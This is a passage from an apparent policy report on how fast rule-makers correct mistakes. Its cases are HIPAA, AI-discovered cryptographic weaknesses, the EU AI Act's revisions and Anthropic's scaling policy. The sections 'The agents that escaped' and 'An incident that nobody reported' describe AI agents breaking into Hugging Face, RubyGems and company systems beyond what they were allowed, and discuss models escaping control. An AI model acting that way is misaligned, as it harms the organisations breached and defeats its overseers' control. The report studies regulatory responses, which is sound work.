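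The government's 2026 agenda moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) adds that the rule's status changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and that the dates are only projections. The proposal would give organisations 240 days from publication to comply. If HHS keeps both the new date and the 240-day period, the compliance deadline will be about March 2028, four years after the attack.

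### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Cryptographers have expected for decades that a large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption in common use, including RSA and elliptic-curve methods. In August 2024 NIST published its first "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist such a machine, and it plans to phase out the older methods by 2035. During 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses on their own, which tests how quickly NIST can update its standards. As of 5 December, it had not changed any of them.

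In one case, practice had no reason to change. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The HAWK attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). But HAWK was only a candidate in NIST's selection process, and HAWK-256 was a small version meant as a challenge for researchers. The AES attack covered seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needed an impractical amount of data. NIST's selection process takes years, which delays new standards, but here it gave researchers time to find the flaw in HAWK before anyone relied on it.

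On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a quantum attack that would become relatively stronger against the standards if they were scaled up. At their present sizes, it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks. The group, made up of outside cryptographers, advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. It also urged NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, so that a replacement would be ready if one family failed. This would shorten a correction, because the revision would be finished before the evidence arrived.

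More serious findings remain secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators of classified and military systems the same day to remove several methods it had not approved for them, including some that websites commonly use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected.

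NIST (2026) responded on 3 December by telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and to start with the riskiest systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for withdrawing the older methods but did not name any algorithm. For now the older methods remain approved, and the deadlines President Trump set in June 2026 still give federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

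A browser maker again set the earliest date. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), also published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve that NIST approves. Visitors to a site with a certificate signed with such a key will see a full-page warning. Website owners have 102 days to get a new certificate, whereas Microsoft gave them more than three years' notice on SHA-1.

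Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256, citing only "increased urgency". Soghoian reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that researchers had broken P-256, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. If so, the correction could reach much of the web before the evidence becomes public, which would make the correction lag negative, since it is measured from public evidence. A negative lag is good for users, but outsiders cannot check whether Google has chosen the right target. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders also cannot calculate how long the weaknesses were known before anyone acted.

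### Detection, revision and uptake in years

Detecting the mistake took longest in three of the six cases below, whereas revising the text usually did in the medical device cases. Outsiders published the evidence on passwords, SHA-1 and Dual_EC, and rule-makers could ignore it for years because nobody had yet suffered obvious harm. AI rules that depend on academic research to reveal their mistakes may have the same problem.

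The delays are measured from the October 2010 password study, the February 2005 SHA-1 attack, the August 2007 Dual_EC warning and the February 2024 Change Healthcare attack. Measuring from the surveys of the 1990s would add more than ten years to the password delay, and measuring from the Snowden leak would cut six years from the Dual_EC delay. The detection period ends when the rule-maker first publishes a warning or a draft that accepts the evidence. The P-256 case is left out because there is no public evidence yet to measure from.

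| Mistaken rule | Rule-maker | Detection | Revision | Uptake | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users must change passwords regularly | NIST, guideline of 2017 | 5.6 | 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 6.7 |
| Users must change passwords regularly | PCI council, standard of 2022 | Unknown | 11.5, including detection | 2.0 | 13.5, and the correction is partial |
| SHA-1 is safe for signatures | NIST, for federal agencies | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 on paper | 8.9 on paper |
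| SHA-1 is safe for web certificates | CA/Browser Forum, enforced by browsers | 9.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | About 12 |
| Dual_EC is a sound generator | NIST, standard of 2015 | About 6 | 1.8 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 7.8 |
| Health organisations may rely on passwords alone | HHS, binding rule | None; HHS had already planned a revision | At least 3.4 | 0.7 under the proposal | At least 4.1 |

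## The EU AI Act: one law revised through several instruments

The password and SHA-1 cases each involved several rule-makers with little contact between them. The EU AI Act allows a closer comparison, because it rests on several instruments that the same institutions have been writing in the same years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law, requests the standards that support it, organises the drafting of its codes of practice, writes its guidelines and can amend some of its details by delegated act. Differences in speed between these instruments can't come from differences between industries, as they might between hip implants and web certificates.

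The Act only approximates a natural experiment, because legislators left the hardest technical questions to the standards bodies and delays in one instrument affected the others. The table shows where each instrument stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Planned date | What happened | First revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Now due 2 December 2027 | Digital Omnibus, in force 27 July 2026 |
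| The Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Now due 2 August 2028 | Digital Omnibus |
| Harmonised standards | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October 2026 | None |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | None known; review due by about July 2027 |
| Code of practice on AI-generated content | June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | None known |
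| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Late, and published as a draft | None |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None known |

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone and affect decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Harmonised standards were supposed to help companies meet these duties, but by the spring of 2025 they were late.

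Businesses asked for a delay, but in July 2025 the Commission refused and promised to keep to the timetable, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice*. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a delay itself, in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as backstops. This would have stopped a duty from applying before anyone knew how to comply. But companies would not have known the start date in advance, and Parliament and the member states made the backstops the actual start dates.

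European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that 423 members voted for the text on 16 June 2026, 57 voted against it and 174 abstained. The member states agreed on 29 June, and the amending law, dated 8 July, came into force on 27 July, 250 days after it was proposed. The AI Act had taken 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force. The EU's medical device regulation took more than four and a half years just to be adopted after it was proposed.

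The deadline probably explains much of the speed. If the negotiators had failed, the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied six days later, without the standards, and few legislators wanted that. Mine explosions and air crashes pushed American legislatures to move quickly, but here the pressure came from a date in the law itself. As in Colorado, such a deadline can speed up a correction only before the rule applies.

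After the missed deadline of April 2025, the Commission took almost seven months to accept the problem, and the legislature then took a little over eight months to change the text. Companies did not have to do anything, so uptake added no time. The correction lag was therefore about fifteen months, if the postponement counts as a correction.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed the content of some rules as well as their dates. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law, give the reasons.

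- The definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count merely because it sits inside a regulated product.
- The Act required every company that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.
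- Only providers of high-risk systems could process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to check for bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to other providers and to companies that use AI.

The first two changes loosen duties on companies. For the second, the recitals cite stakeholders' experience and data on the burden, particularly for smaller firms. The third instead changes a limit that had made it harder to find discrimination.

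The legislature also moved some future corrections to a faster instrument, the delegated act. Where a law on a particular type of product already protects people as well as the AI Act does, the Commission can now use such an act to limit the overlapping duties. It may not lower the level of protection, so it can use this power to remove duplication but not to fix a duty that turns out to be useless.

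### The ban on nudification apps

The November proposal did not ban apps that undress people in photographs. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and in some cases children. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Members of Parliament and the member states then added a ban to the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. The recitals refer to the widespread use of such systems since the AI Act was adopted, but do not mention Grok.

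The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal, which is quick for an EU law. But nudification apps had been in the news since 2019, so the Act's list of prohibited practices was already too lax when the Act came into force in August 2024, two years and four months before the ban applied. The Act requires the Commission to review the list regularly, but the ban came from a scandal that happened while an amending law was pending. If it had happened a year earlier, the ban would have required a new legislative proposal.

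Bundling corrections can therefore speed them up as well as slow them down. NIST's ban on password expiry had to wait for the rest of a long revision, whereas lawmakers added the nudification ban to a text that had to pass by August.

The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers may still develop the technical capability. The ban on intimate images of adults excludes cartoons and images made with the person's consent.

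Like other broad duties, this one should stay correct for longer than a list of required filters would, but companies know less in advance about what it requires. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Standards that held up the law

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one standard by October 2026, 41 months after the request.

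The Commission made its request more than a year before the legislature finished the Act, so the committee's experts began work on requirements that politicians were still rewriting. They also found that some legal duties have no accepted test, a problem Buscemi and colleagues describe. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures that let a draft skip the separate final vote if it passed its public enquiry, and assigned small groups of experts to finish late drafts. Critics worried that this would shut out people who rely on the normal procedure to be heard, which is the trade-off between speed and consensus that Mueller and Yoo described.

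After a standard is published, the Official Journal still has to cite it. If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect. The Commission chose to postpone the duties instead, perhaps because its staff would have lacked the same tests as the committee.

The EU legislature changed the AI Act in 250 days because the standards were not ready, although supporters of standards often argue that regulators hold technology back by being slow. According to the Omnibus recitals, the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. In the recitals, the legislature also asks for more standards, which are supposed to build on the late ones, to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and the law on their own type of product.

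The standards bodies have not yet had to correct a harmonised standard under the Act, so nobody can say how long a correction would take. The time needed for a first edition is not a reliable guide, because fixing one clause is less work than writing a whole standard, but the same committee would have to make the correction while still writing other first editions.

### Two codes of practice

General-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standard covered them, so the legislature provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is meant for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

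The first two drafts of the code of practice came out in November and December 2024. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the third was due in mid-February 2025 and appeared on 11 March, when industry groups still objected to its provisions on copyright and transparency and to "burdensome" external risk assessments. The final text was due on 2 May and came out ten weeks late, on 10 July. Andrews reported for the International Association of Privacy Professionals that this was three weeks before the duties began. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes heated discussions around the code.

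The code is voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission will mainly check whether they follow it. Other companies must show compliance in another way, such as a "gap analysis" that compares their own measures with those in the code. They may also receive more requests for information. The Commission uses the code as the benchmark for these companies too, so a mistake in it can affect them even though they never signed.

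The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, can correct the code in three steps.

1. It reviews the text at least every two years, and can propose changes sooner because of new technology, new risks or experience with the Act.
2. It sends the new text to the signatories.
3. Each signatory decides whether to sign again. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time.

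The last step makes it harder to tighten the code than to loosen it. Every signatory would presumably accept a looser text, but one that objected to a stricter reporting duty could decline to sign, and the FAQ leaves unclear whether its old signature would still count. A company that leaves faces more paperwork and more questions. That may be enough to keep a company worried about its reputation, but probably not one facing an expensive new requirement.

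The AI Office does not appear to have begun a revision by early December 2026, and the first review is not due until about July 2027. The interval between reviews affects the correction lag more than the drafting time does. Suppose, for illustration, that drafting takes seven months, about as long as the second code took, and signing another two. If the AI Office acts as soon as evidence appears, the lag is nine months. If it waits for the two-yearly review, drafting starts a year later on average, and the lag is 21 months. For a code that evidence overturns once a year, the longer lag raises the share of time under a wrong rule from 43% to 64%.

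The second code explains how to mark AI-generated content, including deepfakes, so that people and software can recognise it. The Commission set up two working groups in November 2025. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, they drew on 187 written submissions, three workshops and a review of expert studies, and took comments on the first draft until 23 January 2026. The final code came out on 10 June (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026, *Η Κομισιόν προωθεί τη διαφάνεια σε περιεχόμενο της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, Cyprus News Agency). It was on time, 53 days before the start date of the first duty it covers.

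The general-purpose code took more than nine months and left companies 23 days to prepare. It had to set out what developers should do about catastrophic risks, on which experts disagree, whereas labelling is a narrower subject. The Commission may also have learned from the first attempt. If the narrower subject was the main reason for the difference, the AI Office could correct the general-purpose code much faster by reopening a single commitment instead of the whole text.

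### Guidelines and a template on trial

Commission guidelines need no votes from member states or signatures from companies, so they should be the easiest text to keep up to date. Some came out close to the date when the rules they explain began to apply, including those on prohibited practices (4 February 2025, two days after) and on general-purpose models (18 July 2025, two weeks before).

The Commission was late with the guidelines on high-risk systems, which matter to far more companies. The Act required it to publish them by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported early that year that the Commission had missed the date, and the Commission later published a draft for comment. A company preparing for the original August deadline could not find out from the Commission whether it was covered. The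 postponement of that deadline made the delay less harmful, but it hardly justified the delay, because it had not yet become law when the guidelines were due.

When the law changes, its guidelines go out of date. For example, the 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices predate the nudification ban, so a provider who relies on them alone will miss a rule that carries the Act's highest fines.

The Commission can also clarify a code without rewriting it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets the general-purpose code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The commitment requires a developer to allocate four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and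 to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The study interprets the wording from its text, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

This took fifteen months from the publication of the code, but no company had to sign anything. The method suits vague rules. It can't remove a commitment that targets the wrong thing, and developers are free to argue for a different reading.

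The Commission is taking a more promising approach to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must complete before they use a high-risk system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template, is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked organisations to volunteer to fill it in. The duty begins on 2 December 2027. Such a trial can show that a rule is impossible to follow before anyone has to comply with it, and trials would work for standards and codes too.

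### The threshold that has not moved

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. If the presumption stands, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

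The legislature expected the number to go out of date, and told the Commission to amend it by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware made that necessary. After the Commission adopts such an act, Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. A correction could take well under a year.

People have called for changing the threshold since 2025. That April, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, although it was meant to pick out a small group at the frontier. Their forecast suggested that the threshold was becoming too strict. Raising it to 10²⁶, the threshold California uses, would have been an obvious response.

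The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026, and its caution now looks better than it did. Kaplan's evidence suggests that California's threshold misses some frontier models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers those models unless they were trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission had followed the forecasts, it would have replaced a rule that was too strict with one that was too lax. Waiting only meant some extra paperwork for developers of weaker models.

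That may have been luck, because strong models could also fall below 10²⁵ as training requires less compute. Adopting a better proxy, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, would be a bigger change than revising the figure, although the Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

Meanwhile, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, and that an alert also allows the AI Office to request documents, test the model and ask for measures. These powers limit the damage from a bad threshold without changing it, as long as the panel learns about the model. That may be hard if the developer uses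 the model only internally.

### The agents that escaped

In the summer of 2026, security incidents tested the Act, probably sooner than its drafters had expected. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office under the Act, but California's reporting rule did not cover it.

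Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The AI Office could not enforce the rules until its powers began on 2 August. The procedure for testing models and imposing fines came into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure sets out how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can reply to its preliminary findings.

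By the third week of September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, to more than 30 providers. It asked how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests to both companies. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor.

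The Commission asked more questions in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

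The five months from the Hugging Face hack to the verge of formal proceedings were slow compared with the pace of AI, though fast for most regulators. Staffing may partly explain the delay. Pisonero Hernández reported in June for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but Voss is not one of its usual allies.

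### An incident that nobody reported

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble in May at RubyGems, a site where programmers share software for the Ruby language. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the site stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May, reopened sign-ups four days later and had to delete over 500 malicious files. The public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were involved until 11 September, when independent security researchers disclosed it. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

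A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported. The company had also not reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty had applied since August 2025, but nobody could fine a developer for ignoring it until August 2026.

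OpenAI may have had an argument for staying silent. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A four-day pause at a software site may not qualify. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes further. Its reporting deadlines range from two to fifteen days depending on severity (Jones Day, 2025), with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even under the code, what counts as "serious" is open to judgement, and the company is the first to decide.

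Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, object that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The rule depends on the party with the greatest stake in the outcome to start the process. A regulator can punish a failure to report only if someone else finds out, and at RubyGems that took outsiders four months. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that makes a similar complaint about the Act as a whole. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check what developers declare, for instance about their use of computing power.

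OpenAI was the quickest to change its practice. On 16 September, five days after the researchers published their account, it disclosed further cases of its models behaving in unintended ways and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents sooner. It may already have been preparing this, and it can change the framework at any time. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take reporting seriously, but it has not changed the Act's definition or the code.

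### Models still in testing

The Act may not apply to these incidents at all. It excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but legislators wrote that for planned trials outside a laboratory, whereas an agent's escape from a test is unplanned.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases.

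Other lawyers doubt that the Act reaches so far. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

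The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since a duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model is of little use if it starts only on release. But the text gives the lawyers' reading some support, because the exclusion explicitly names testing. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter, and they would probably do so only after a company challenged a Commission fine, which would take years.

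The Commission could act sooner in several ways. It could publish guidelines that state its reading and define "serious" with examples such as RubyGems. That might take a few months, although a court could reject the reading. It could ask signatories to accept a code that covers incidents during testing, whether or not the Act requires it, since companies can promise more than the law requires. Or it could propose amending the exclusion, though this time the legislature would have no August deadline to meet.

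So far the Commission has not accepted that anything needs correcting. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist and wants the AI Office to have the staff and political backing to use them. If they are right, the Act was never mistaken on this point and the Commission only has to enforce it. Otherwise, the detection stage began in July and is still under way.

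Even a victory in court might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He would rather have regulators state which precautions they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem. Such a rule could also be wrong, but companies would find out quickly because they would have to run their tests under it.

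## Whether faster revision produces better rules

The correction lag measures how soon a regime replaces a mistaken rule, not whether the new rule is better. The formula for the share of time under a wrong rule has so far assumed that the new rule is always better. If the EU had raised its compute threshold when researchers' forecasts first suggested doing so, the change would have been quick but, on Kaplan's evidence, wrong.

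### Revisions that fail

Suppose a share q of revisions leaves the rule wrong, because the new text keeps the old fault or adds a new one. The rule-maker then needs another L years to try again. On average it needs 1/(1 − q) attempts, so the rule stays wrong for L/(1 − q) years instead of L. The share of time under a wrong rule becomes rL / (1 − q + rL).

The table assumes that evidence overturns a correct rule after a year on average (r = 1). The longest lag is about as long as Colorado's.

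| Share of revisions that fail (q) | Lag of 0.25 years | Lag of 0.7 years | Lag of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 41% | 71% |
| One in ten | 22% | 44% | 74% |
| Half | 33% | 58% | 83% |
| Four in five | 56% | 78% | 93% |

A body that revises a rule in three months, but whose revisions fail four times in five, has a mistaken rule in place about 56% of the time. A body that takes about eight months and fails once in ten has one in place about 44% of the time. The three-month body could fail two times in three and still do about as well as the slower one. A body that takes two and a half years has a mistaken rule in place 71% of the time even if every revision succeeds.

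The formula favors fast bodies in one way, because it assumes that people notice a failed revision as quickly as they noticed the original mistake. Companies rarely complain when a rule becomes too lax. Suppose that when the three-month body corrects a rule that is too strict, it makes the rule too lax three times in ten. If each overshoot lasts two years, until an incident exposes it, the rule is wrong for an average of 0.85 years per cycle, or 46% of the time. Without the overshoots, the figure would be 20%.

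Nobody seems to have measured q for any of the four regimes. It cannot be inferred from the number of amendments. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in the 29 months to February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists four more by 8 July. These revisions could mean that the company was learning faster or that it was failing more often. Taking longer does not guarantee a low q either, since the FDA rules that spent longest under White House review tended to come out weaker.

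### Four tests

Loosening a rule can correct it if the old version was too strict, so the direction of a change does not show whether it was justified. The rule-maker's own description does not help much, because nearly everyone who changes a rule calls the change an improvement. Four questions are more useful for judging a change.

1. What evidence prompted the change? It should show that the rule was too strict, too lax, aimed at the wrong thing or impossible to follow.
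2. Did the rule-maker publish the evidence, so that outsiders could check it?
3. Does the new text follow from the evidence? A missing test method may justify a later start date, but it does not justify a weaker duty.
4. Can the rule-maker undo the change, and would that also undo its effects?

A change that moves the date but leaves the faulty text alone is a delay. A change that relaxes a duty when the evidence does not support doing so is only a loosening. A change that passes all four tests can still be wrong, but outsiders will find the error sooner.

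### The Omnibus postponement

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards, common specifications and guidelines first. The law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses had worried about the August 2026 date for the same reason.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU has only bought itself time, because the AI Act's main problems lie in its design. The standards are meant to cover sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits a hospital may mean little to a police force. The Omnibus lets a single notified body check a product under both the AI Act and the law on that type of product, but this helps only if enough bodies qualify for both.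 Europe's shortage of device certifiers suggests that she is right to worry. She also objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the compute threshold. This objection is weaker because the threshold is meant for those developers.

The missing standards were public evidence for the postponement, but it is less clear whether their absence was the real obstacle. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act did legally need enforcement bodies in the member states. Several governments were late in setting these up, so some of those that approved the delay had helped to cause it.

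The retreat may also have had political causes. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) attributes it to pressure from the United States and competition from China. The Commission changed its mind about a delay after the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. This timing supports the lawmakers' account but does not rule out Fattahi's.

Late standards do justify a later date. The Commission's first version, which tied the duties to the readiness of standards, followed the evidence more closely than the fixed dates lawmakers adopted. Under the fixed dates, the duties will wait until December even if the standards are ready early in 2027. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, or lawmakers will have to postpone the duties again.

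Postponing the duties did not correct any that were mistaken. The law firm Kennedys observed in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal left the substantive duties for high-risk systems unchanged. The final text did change some content, and Raposo praises its ban on nudification apps because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it. The campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) also praises the ban but says of the rest that "a delay is not a solution".

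The postponement corrected a start date that many companies could not sensibly meet, but it also took away sixteen months of protection against faulty hiring or credit systems, which the legislature cannot restore by moving the dates again. The correction lag continues for the design problems that Raposo describes.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised that if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, the company would already have matching safeguards in place or would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

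On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones, including protection against theft of a model by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The capability thresholds were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
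- Governments had not acted as the company had hoped when it wrote the policy.
- No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

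Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy also did some harm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that it put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to stop, so staff had a reason not to declare it. He also worries that the focus on preventing model theft drew effort away from ordinary security.

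The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the change to the policy a broken promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People relied on these assurances when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Yet Habryka also calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later. Much of their complaint is that the company benefited for more than two years from a promise it was not going to keep.

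Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let the company relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz replies that the old clause required someone else to be reckless first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold before anyone else does.

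Anthropic's evidence supports part of the rewrite. It has first-hand experience with biology tests and described the problem publicly. But unclear thresholds and unreachable safeguards are reasons to write clearer thresholds and define safeguards that a company can reach. Anthropic considered defining easier safeguards but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Only the argument about competition directly supports dropping the pause, and that argument was a forecast. The new policy also left out radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

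The company needed no outside approval for the rewrite, but it was not especially quick. Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year. If RAND's May 2024 report counts as the first public evidence that the rule was impossible to follow, the company took 21 months to change the text.

Soon after the change, in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, such a model would have needed protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without something like a pause, potentially of years. Anthropic removed the rule just before it would have taken effect, which either prevented a bad rule from doing serious damage or discarded a good one.

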